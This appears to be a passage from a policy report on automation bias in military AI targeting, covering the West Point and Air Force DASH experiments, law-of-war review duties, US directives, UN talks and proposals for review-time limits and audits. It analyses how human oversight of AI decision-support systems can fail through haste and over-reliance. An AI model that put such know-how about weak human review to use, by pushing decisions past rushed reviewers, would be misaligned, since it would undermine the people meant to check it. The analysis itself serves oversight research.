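Horowitz and Kahn ran the test first, in 2022, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could lead wary users to rely on it too much.

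However, the evidence for the top of that curve is limited. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so a high score mostly reflected experience and familiarity with AI.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the test for a little course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

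The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ, but in both the cadets switched about three-fifths as often as the public.

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Neither group distinguished much between an AI and a human adviser.

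It makes sense to trust a system more if it has been well tested. In this experiment, however, a "tested" adviser was wrong as often as an untested one, so the label gave officers no reason to trust it more. Even a true label could mislead officers who respond to it, if the system passed its tests in one kind of terrain and they are using it in another.

The main results cover the five easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

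| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals suggest they also counted most of the trials in which it agreed. The cadets classified 1,180 easier aircraft (236 × 5), and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine versions of the test, so about 524 trials should have included AI advice of any kind. That is close to the 516 trials in their table.

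Counting all trials makes automation bias look rarer than it was. The headline figure for the cadets, 3.9 per cent, is a share of all 516 trials, but only about half of those had wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in roughly 20 of 258 trials, or 8 per cent, about twice the headline figure. They still did much better than the public, who followed it in about 18 per cent. The paper's statistical model, which uses only trials with wrong advice, gives nearly the same results, 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

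The figures for rejected good advice have a worse problem, because they apparently include cadets who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it. This count can't support the paper's conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues themselves note that a person who doesn't switch may be confident in the first answer, without distrusting the machine.

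### Did training make the difference?

The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI and were more cautious about it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI, so this training could plausibly explain the result.

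The data only weakly support this explanation. In the statistical model, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Being a West Point cadet predicted better results, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. The public took the test in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets all came from one American institution and were much better at recognising the aircraft from the start. The model adjusts for practice scores, but these come from only five rounds and are a rough measure of skill.

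Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training was the cause. To find out, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of cadets to an AI course and test everyone afterwards.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

While Kahn and colleagues tested students, the US Air Force tried AI tools with working battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Its 2025 experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), took place in Las Vegas. For each experiment, software companies and an Air Force team had about two weeks to build tools for one part of the battle managers' work.

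In the first experiment, software suggested what could be done about an object on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). In the second, the software matched weapons to targets (U.S. Department of War, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*). The third required complete courses of action, or plans with several steps (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

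| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Not published | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| With software | Average decision time cut to a seventh | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality of the results | Errors on a par with people's, and three times as many valid solutions | Accuracy on a par with people's | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

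The times for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the series and is quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). They imply that the software produced a set of plans 120 times faster and was 400 times faster per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, described its recommendations as sixteen times faster. The officials were evidently measuring different things, and they didn't say what.

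### Plans that would not work

Claude told reporters that the plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". In an example he gave, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect the target. A battle manager could miss this mistake because the weapon and the target would otherwise match. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "checks and balances", and said that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check the plans.

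In one hour, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who checked all of one company's solutions in that hour would have about three minutes for each problem, or 0.6 seconds for each solution. The software ranked the solutions, so a battle manager who read only the top five for each problem would have about 36 seconds for each. The quality of those few then matters much more than the quality of all 6,000, but the Air Force has published no separate figure for it.

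Ohlund said that a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. At least two-thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations therefore had the same cause. A battle manager who knows about such a flaw can spot it whenever it recurs, but one who doesn't may choose a bad plan however carefully she compares the top five options, because all five may share the flaw.

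The battle managers also liked it when the tools gave reasons for their rankings. One airman's account suggests that these reasons made them more confident in their decisions, but that shows only that the reasons were persuasive.

### Who scored the plans

The comparison of 97 per cent with 48 per cent in DASH 3 is the strongest evidence in the series that software can reduce errors in planning. But the Air Force organised the experiment and scored the results itself, and its release doesn't define "viable and tactically valid", identify the judges or state whether they knew which plans came from software. An officer enthusiastic about a tool could unintentionally mark its plans more generously.

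The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, and the release gives no score for the others. The comparison is roughly between the best of one group and the average of another.

The experiment also put people under stress and gave them an hour for problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Both sides received about 20 pages of background documents. People forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. But the winning company had first cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written instructions into a form its software could use. A fairer test would give people a week to prepare too.

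None of the tools was ready for operational use, but one produced far more usable plans when the problems were unfamiliar and time was short. This result is important because officers in a real war may well face those conditions.

In DASH 1, the same battle managers worked through similar scenarios, first without the tools and then with them, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The Air Force could separate the effect of practice from that of the tools by having half of the teams use the tools first.

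Although the releases report how often the software was right, they also leave out how often the battle managers noticed when it was wrong, which is the result that matters most for human review.

### Where the saved time went

The follow-up experiment in May 2026 linked three tools, which identified objects, matched forces to them and drafted plans. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. At about ten minutes per task, the team could have done one task and spent the remaining 40 minutes or more checking it, but Sochia described the gain as extra tasks.

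Linked tools can also make errors harder to trace. If each of the three tools is right nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A battle manager who checks the final plan may have no reason to recheck the first step, where the software identified the object.

### Checking against the clock

Horowitz and Kahn consider it established that time pressure makes people rely more on machines, so they did not set out to test it. Their experiment can't easily isolate the effect either, because they varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft participants could see. Research in medicine allows a cleaner comparison.

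In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images without AI and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's estimate available. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced the harm that time pressure had done when they worked alone. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer with it. Earlier medical studies found rates between 6 and 11 per cent.

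The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it pushed the experts' resulting wrong answers further from the truth. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in frequency. If 7 per cent refers to all 560 estimates made with AI, there were only about 39 reversals to compare.

The larger errors arose because hurried experts leaned more on the AI's number. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

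weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A person who first says 40 per cent, hears 70 and settles on 55 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues, who used a related statistical model, found that the pathologists gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and more when time was short.

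Targeting staff make similar estimates when they judge how many civilians are in a building. Suppose an officer thinks there are 20, the software's estimate is 5, and the limit for the strike is 15. If he gives the software's estimate a weight of 0.3, his final estimate is 15.5 and the strike is forbidden. At a weight of 0.5, his final estimate is 12.5 and he can approve it. He has not accepted the software's figure, and he may feel that he exercised his own judgment.

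Rosbach and colleagues cite other studies of time pressure, some of which found that people relied more on automation when hurried, and some that they relied on it less. A person short of time may accept the advice because checking it is slow, or ignore it because even reading it takes time. Which happens probably depends on how the screen presents the advice and how much work it takes to reject it.

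The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Targeting software that lets a user accept a label with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would also make correction the harder option, and a growing queue would leave less time for the extra work.

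### When mistakes are rare

People can become worse at checking a tool as the tool improves. A review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Varying accuracy gives people regular reminders to check. A related effect occurs in image searches, including simulated baggage screening, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

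A better tool can be safer overall even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. In an invented example, one tool drafts 100 plans, 30 of them bad, and alert reviewers catch 24, leaving 6. A better tool drafts 100 plans, 3 of them bad, and complacent reviewers catch only 1, leaving 2, although the share of bad plans caught has fallen from 80 per cent to 33 per cent.

The advantage disappears if the force uses the better tool to produce ten times as many plans. There would again be 30 bad plans, and reviewers who still caught only a third of them would let 20 through.

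How often the advice is wrong in an experiment therefore affects what we can learn from the results. Participants in the aircraft test received wrong advice about half the time, though nobody told them so. An officer whose system is right 97 times in 100 has much less reason to be suspicious, so she could miss a larger share of errors than the cadets did. Wrong advice could also affect her more seriously, because she has had little practice in recovering from it.

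### Good advice that people refuse

Algorithm aversion may still be real, even though the count in the West Point study is doubtful. The War Zone mentions a test by the Pentagon's research agency in which a fighter pilot turned off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. If the DASH 3 scores are roughly right, a planner in that experiment who insisted on his own plan would often have chosen a worse one.

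People often have reasons for refusing advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software, summarises research on people and notes that false alarms are a common reason they don't use automated tools. The behaviour of the F-35 supervisors fits this finding.

Using a helpful tool can quickly change people's attitudes towards it. Henley quotes Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who came to DASH 3 sceptical and left with more trust in the software because some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions". She treated them as a starting point and added to them, which is a good way to use an imperfect plan if there is time to complete it.

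A force can't judge its reviewers by how often they disagree with the machine, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation will never show automation bias but will also reject all the good ones.

### Remedies

*Trusting the Tool* reports that making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, probably because they have already looked at the evidence and can compare the advice with it. This also removes most of the time saved, because an analyst who must examine an image before seeing the software's label spends as long on it as they would without the software. A busy cell could therefore do this only for a sample of cases or for the most dangerous decisions.

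The aircraft test and the pathology study both had this remedy built in, because they collected a first answer before showing the advice. People who see the machine's answer first might do worse. Maven's users see it first when a yellow box appears around an object before they have formed a view of it.

A second option is to show reviewers the reasons for a recommendation, but the evidence for this is mixed. Explanations can increase over-reliance, because a plausible reason makes a wrong answer more convincing. They reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task from scratch. At Minab, a reviewer could easily have checked the words "naval facility" if a recent photograph had appeared beside them. A high score given to a man in Gaza would be much harder to check from a list of the phone habits behind it, because a reviewer can't tell from the list whether he is a militant.

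Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, wants to keep early uses of AI narrow for a similar reason. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that with narrow uses, operators can still have a fairly good sense of what the result should look like. That approach would suit a tool that picks one weapon for one target better than one that drafts a whole day of attacks.

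Managers can also plant known errors among the real cases. Airport X-ray software does this by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and then telling the screener whether they spotted it. Planted errors can be used to measure reviewers' performance, including that of Maven's reviewers, and they also make errors less rare. If 3 of 100 plans are bad and a supervisor plants 7 more bad ones, the reviewer meets about one bad plan in 11 instead of one in 33. In a live targeting system, though, someone would have to ensure that a false target could never reach a launch crew. None of the experiments described here tested planted errors on military reviewers.

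### Staff at work

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its participants were students who judged ten drawings of aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes. A targeting officer, by contrast, may work a 12-hour shift with several sources of information and a superior who wants more targets. The researchers suggest repeating the test with sergeants and mid-career officers.

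The test also covers only one kind of automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice. It doesn't measure how often they overlook something the machine failed to flag, because participants could revise an answer only after getting advice. The test therefore leaves out cases like Minab, where, by Bloomberg's account, some staff expected a warning about old data and none came.

Tests of individuals also don't capture the effect of orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with the bias of the person at the screen. They take this view of Gaza in a footnote that cites Washington Post reporting. They say the early accounts of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. They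 suggest that experiments with whole teams could test the effect of such procedures. These experiments would also show whether a second reviewer checks the first one's work or assumes it is sound.

The Air Force may already have some of the missing data. Its 711th Human Performance Wing recorded the performance and workload of battle managers in DASH 2, and the Air Force was still collecting workload data at its latest event, in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Matching these records with the scores for each plan could show whether battle managers chose more unworkable plans as their workload rose. The published accounts don't include that comparison.

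## Rules and proposals for keeping enough time to review

No published experiment shows how much worse military reviewers get as their workload rises, so anyone drafting a rule on review time has little data for setting a limit. The law of war doesn't set one either. It lists what an attacker must find out before and during an attack, but the attacker has to judge how long that takes.

### What an attacker must check

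The main duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but most of these duties are widely regarded as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and may not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, adds that these duties depend on the attacker being able to foresee how its tools will perform.

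The duties need time at different points. Analysts can verify that a building is a military target days ahead, though their finding may go out of date. Weighing civilian harm requires recent information about who is there. To cancel an attack, someone must still be watching shortly before the bomb falls and be able to reach the crew. A force that does all its review in one approval three days early may verify the target well but have nobody available to cancel the attack.

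"Feasible" depends on the circumstances at the time, including operational constraints, which is why the law sets no minimum review time. A soldier under fire from a tank can verify at a glance that it is a military target, while it may take days to find out who lives in an apartment block. A five-minute minimum would endanger the soldier and do little for the people in the block, and an army might start to treat five minutes as enough for every target. But a flexible standard is hard to enforce, because an investigator has no number to compare with the records and often only the attacker knows what the circumstances were.

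Human Rights Watch argues that a force may not "manufacture the very time pressure that it then invokes" to excuse a failure to take precautions. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law, and an army could answer that speed has military value, which counts in judging which precautions are feasible. The argument is strongest when waiting would have brought little military disadvantage, as in the attack on the school in Minab, where the attackers chose the date. It is weaker when a commander hurries to hit missile launchers before their crews disperse them.

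### The Pentagon's directive

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels".

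With some exceptions, the directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops use it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need this senior review. They may still find possible targets, point them out to the operator and help rank them. The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapon systems.

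If targeting software such as Maven is not a weapon system, the directive doesn't apply to it. If it counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it must meet the general requirements for testing, training and clear screens, but it doesn't need senior review, because a person selects each target. In both cases, a person's approval keeps the software out of the strictest review, even if that person spends very little time on each target.

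The directive's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon comes close to a rule about time, because the operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requires enough time to prevent that damage rather than a fixed number of seconds. A similar rule for decision-support systems could limit nominations to a rate at which reviewers can find and reject the bad ones before anyone acts on them.

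### A late rewrite and an unfinished bill

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive on 16 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

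Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new text sped up weapons delivery, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their judgment.

CSIS wants the rewritten directive to cover software as well as drones and munitions. It would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software that directs a force, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would cover a future version of Maven that attacks on its own, but not the current one, whose users choose each target. But CSIS also expects the definition to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include software that only nominates targets. The Pentagon would have to decide which definition it meant, since only the broader one would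 bring people who review nominations under the directive.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called for strong safeguards in the same bill.

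None of this was law by late November. The House narrowly passed its version in July, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a final text.

A guarantee of human authority would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the decision, but it would not give them the time, information and understanding they need to intervene meaningfully. An officer with 20 seconds per target has full authority but little time to review each one. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times).

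### Geneva, November 2026

The UN's main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

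That was less than most governments wanted. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal talks on a binding instrument, and about 100 states supported binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible.

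Even a strict treaty would probably not cover most of the systems described in earlier sections. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the treaty talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The armies that use Maven, Gospel and Lavender say that a person makes the decision to attack.

Governments discuss decision-support systems in other forums. In June 2026 the UN held informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general, and several groups of states have signed declarations on its responsible use. Human Rights Watch criticizes these declarations for relying on the term "responsibility", which is vague enough to obscure states' existing duties.

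### Why a human in the loop solves one problem and not the other

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Forces use autonomous weapons only to carry out attacks, while decision-support systems also help to set goals, build target lists and assess results. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

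A treaty requiring a person to approve every attack would change how autonomous weapons work, but decision-support systems already meet that requirement. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the person using such a system can become a passive approver. Rules for decision-support systems have to address the conditions under which people approve attacks.

The paper adds that the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support can blur in practice. Suppose one system attacks unless its operator objects within ten seconds, and another attacks only if its operator clicks within ten seconds. The first is an autonomous weapon and the second is decision support, but both operators have the same ten seconds to notice a mistake. The difference still matters for safety, because if both operators freeze, only the first system attacks.

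Blanchard and Bruun consider three options: add decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no special approach. They think any of these is defensible and that the choice depends on political and institutional will. The existing talks in Geneva have covered human control for more than ten years, but their consensus rule would let the same few states delay progress on decision-support systems too. A new process could use a different voting rule, though the military powers could decline to join. If states take no special approach, each army will continue to set its own limits on speed.

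### A moratorium, and limits that fit human minds

In its June briefing, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It joined a demand by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations. The moratorium would last until states met conditions including reliable data, transparency and meaningful human control. For control to be meaningful, the system's speed and scale must stay within the cognitive capacities of the people who use it.

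Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini propose "extended meaningful human control", which applies a demand first made of autonomous weapons to software that advises people. Their conditions for reviewers, such as being able to judge the software's interpretation of the data, take time to meet even when the software is right.

Both proposals focus on what a reviewer can actually do, which improves on rules that require only that a reviewer exist. But neither provides a way to measure it. "Cognitive capacity" has no agreed unit, and a commander can sincerely believe that his staff are coping when they are not.

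The moratorium's scope also depends on what counts as basing work on AI. An analyst who looks at a truck because software drew a box round it has in some sense done so, and a moratorium that covered her work would end most uses of Maven. One limited to decisions that rest mainly on a machine's score would ban the kind of list that officers described in Gaza but allow many other uses. Either version is politically unlikely. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force (Military Times), and the United States would not accept a mandate to negotiate a treaty even on weapons that fire by themselves.

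### Software that takes targets off the list

A broad moratorium would also stop software that protects civilians. Supporters of military AI argue that tired and frightened people make terrible mistakes that machines can help prevent. Software could compare every target with public maps, suggest a smaller bomb, or keep watching a building after it is approved as a target and alert the crew if people arrive. This last use would help forces meet their duty to cancel an attack, which few have the staff to carry out for hundreds of targets.

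Suppose that each day civilians move into 5 of 300 buildings already approved as targets. Officers with time to recheck 30 buildings a day, chosen at random, would find an average of one occupied building every two days. If software monitored all 300 and raised 20 alerts a day, 4 of them correct, the same officers could check every alert and find four of the five occupied buildings.

Such tools could even make the law stricter in practice. An attacker must take every feasible precaution, and a check that once took an analyst an hour is much more feasible when it takes a second. A commander who had the tool and didn't use it would find it harder to argue that he had taken every feasible precaution.

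There is little published evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm in a real war, as the cases of Somalia and Gaza show. The claim is more plausible for tools that warn of possible civilian sites than for tools that nominate targets. A family may die if software wrongly nominates a house, while a false warning that a military depot may be a clinic takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time or delays a strike.

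States could restrict software that adds targets and allow software that can only remove or delay them. The rule would need careful drafting, because a program that seems protective can also enable strikes. In Gaza, according to officers, low estimates from a program that estimates how many civilians are in a building let strikes go ahead. Such a program would count as protective only if its estimates could stop a strike but not authorise one.

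### From a legal duty to a number of minutes

Human Rights Watch holds that the law presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment. This suggests testing a particular strike by whether the reviewer realistically had time to make the legal assessment.

Reviewing a proposed strike on an apartment building might take an hour: 5 minutes to read the evidence, 10 to compare it with a recent image, 30 to find out who is inside, and 15 to weigh the harm and consider a smaller weapon. If the reviewer logs only two minutes, she can't have made the assessment alone, whatever form she signed, and unless colleagues had done parts of it earlier, nobody made the full assessment. Logging an hour doesn't prove that she reviewed the strike properly, because she may have spent 50 minutes of it waiting for a file to load.

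A force could set a minimum review time by planting errors in the target list and measuring how many reviewers catch in different amounts of time. Suppose reviewers of ordinary buildings catch 50 per cent of the planted errors with 5 minutes per target, 80 per cent with 15, 88 per cent with 30 and 90 per cent with 60. Going from 30 minutes to 60 adds only 2 percentage points, so the force would have good grounds for setting 30 minutes as its minimum for such buildings. It would need separate minimums for other kinds of target, and new ones whenever the software changed.

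### How many reviewers it takes

If each kind of target has a minimum review time, a planner can calculate how many staff the reviews require. The figures here are invented and describe a force that receives 300 target nominations a day.

| Kind of target | Number per day | Minutes each | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles in open country | 150 | 10 | 25 |
| Buildings with no known civilians nearby | 100 | 30 | 50 |
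| Buildings with civilians living or working nearby | 50 | 120 | 100 |
| All targets | 300 | 35 on average | 175 |

After breaks, handovers and meetings, a reviewer on a 12-hour shift may have 8 hours left for review. The planner should not fill all 8, because queues grow without limit when a team has no slack. If the planner fills 80 per cent of that time, each reviewer supplies 6.4 hours, so 175 hours of review a day requires 175 ÷ 6.4, or 28 reviewers on duty when rounded up. If they work five days in seven, the force needs 28 × 7 ÷ 5, or 40 people, again rounded up.

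The same calculation gives a cap on how many targets a force can accept each day. A force with only 20 trained reviewers has about 91 hours of review a day, enough for 156 targets of this mix. If it accepts all 300, the average review time falls from 35 minutes to 18. If new software raises nominations to 1,500 a day, the force needs about 192 reviewers to keep the 35-minute average. Commanders could ask for this figure before they buy the software.

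### What each measure changes

The practical measures each change a different part of this calculation, and a force can formally comply with any one of them without improving its reviews.

| Measure | What it changes | How a force could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on items | The number of items to review | Bundle several buildings into one target |
| Minimum review time | The time for each item | Let the clock run while the reviewer does something else |
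| More reviewers | Total reviewer hours | Assign untrained staff, or raise the volume too |
| Review by risk class | How the hours are shared among items | Put doubtful targets in the low-risk class |
| Audits with known errors | Nothing directly, but they show what share of errors reviewers catch | Plant errors that are easy to spot |
| Pause when the backlog passes a limit | The rate at which new items arrive | Hurry, so that the backlog never reaches the limit |

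A cap has to apply to the number of strike nominations sent to reviewers, because a force that limits itself to 100 strikes a day can still overwhelm them with 2,000 nominations.

Sorting targets by risk doesn't create more review time, but it lets reviewers spend more of it on targets where a mistake is likely or would do serious harm. But someone has to sort the targets before anyone has reviewed them, and a sorter who relied on the database label might have given the Minab school only a short check. A better scheme would also use facts that don't depend on the label, such as when a person last verified the site and how far it is from the nearest homes.

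A planner can calculate the queue length at which the force should pause new cases. If a team finishes ten reviews an hour and the evidence is good for six hours, that limit is 60 cases. But overworked reviewers tend to shorten each check before they let a queue build up, and then the pause never starts. The rule would work better with a second trigger, such as a fall in the typical review time or in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

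Audits seem the best place to start, since without them a force can only guess at the right cap, minimum or class. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the September hearing that small changes in a statistical AI's inputs can produce very different outputs, so the planted errors should include machine mistakes that no human analyst would make. He also wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards (Military Times).

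The audits would need to be run by someone outside the chain of command, and the Pentagon has been losing the staff who might do it. Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate a centre for protecting civilians, but in May 2026 its inspector general found that the wider programme had lost or reassigned personnel, that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and that the senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

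### Losing to a faster enemy

Many officers would object to all of these limits, arguing that a slower force loses to a faster one. CSIS expects the first country with software that can direct a whole autonomous force to gain an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power, and argues that people can't keep up with the data or the pace. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions in Ukraine, and a single attack by a small piloted drone can take three to six people. A side that needs only one person per drone can fly several times as many with the same number of people.

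Other militaries are speeding up for the same reason. In 2025 the British army tested a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, its backers presented it as a way to cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes and to double the army's lethality.

Rules cannot give operators more time to review incoming missiles or drones. If 20 drones reach a ship within a minute, one operator has three seconds for each. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already treats such attacks as a special case. It waives senior review of supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided the weapons target equipment, not people.

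In a planned strike, by contrast, a long review need not lower the rate of fire if enough people start early and work on different targets at once. Assuming a cost of $200,000 a year each, the 40 reviewers in the example would cost $8 million a year, the price of four cruise missiles at $2 million each. Finding them is harder than paying for them, because experienced targeting officers are scarce. A country attacked by surprise also doesn't get the notice it needs to start early.

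Careful review can also make a force more effective. In an invented example, one army fires 300 missiles a day, 15 per cent of them at the wrong places, while its opponent takes longer to review targets, fires 270 and gets 4 per cent wrong. The first army hits 255 real targets and makes 45 mistakes. The second hits 259 and makes 11, with 30 fewer missiles. A force that rejected too many good targets would do worse, but the example shows that approving targets faster does not necessarily make a force more successful.

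It's also unclear how far ahead the competition is. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest, but later says Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

The difficult cases are moving targets, such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives away within ten minutes. A 30-minute review would let it escape to fire again, perhaps at a town. A force can do much of the review before the fighting starts. Lawyers and analysts can map the homes and clinics in an area, mark the zones where a strike would need a longer check, and settle which weapons are acceptable in the rest of the area. When a launcher appears, the officer on duty then only has to confirm that it is a launcher and that nobody has moved in beside it. She may be able to do that in a minute or two if she isn't also handling 50 other alerts.
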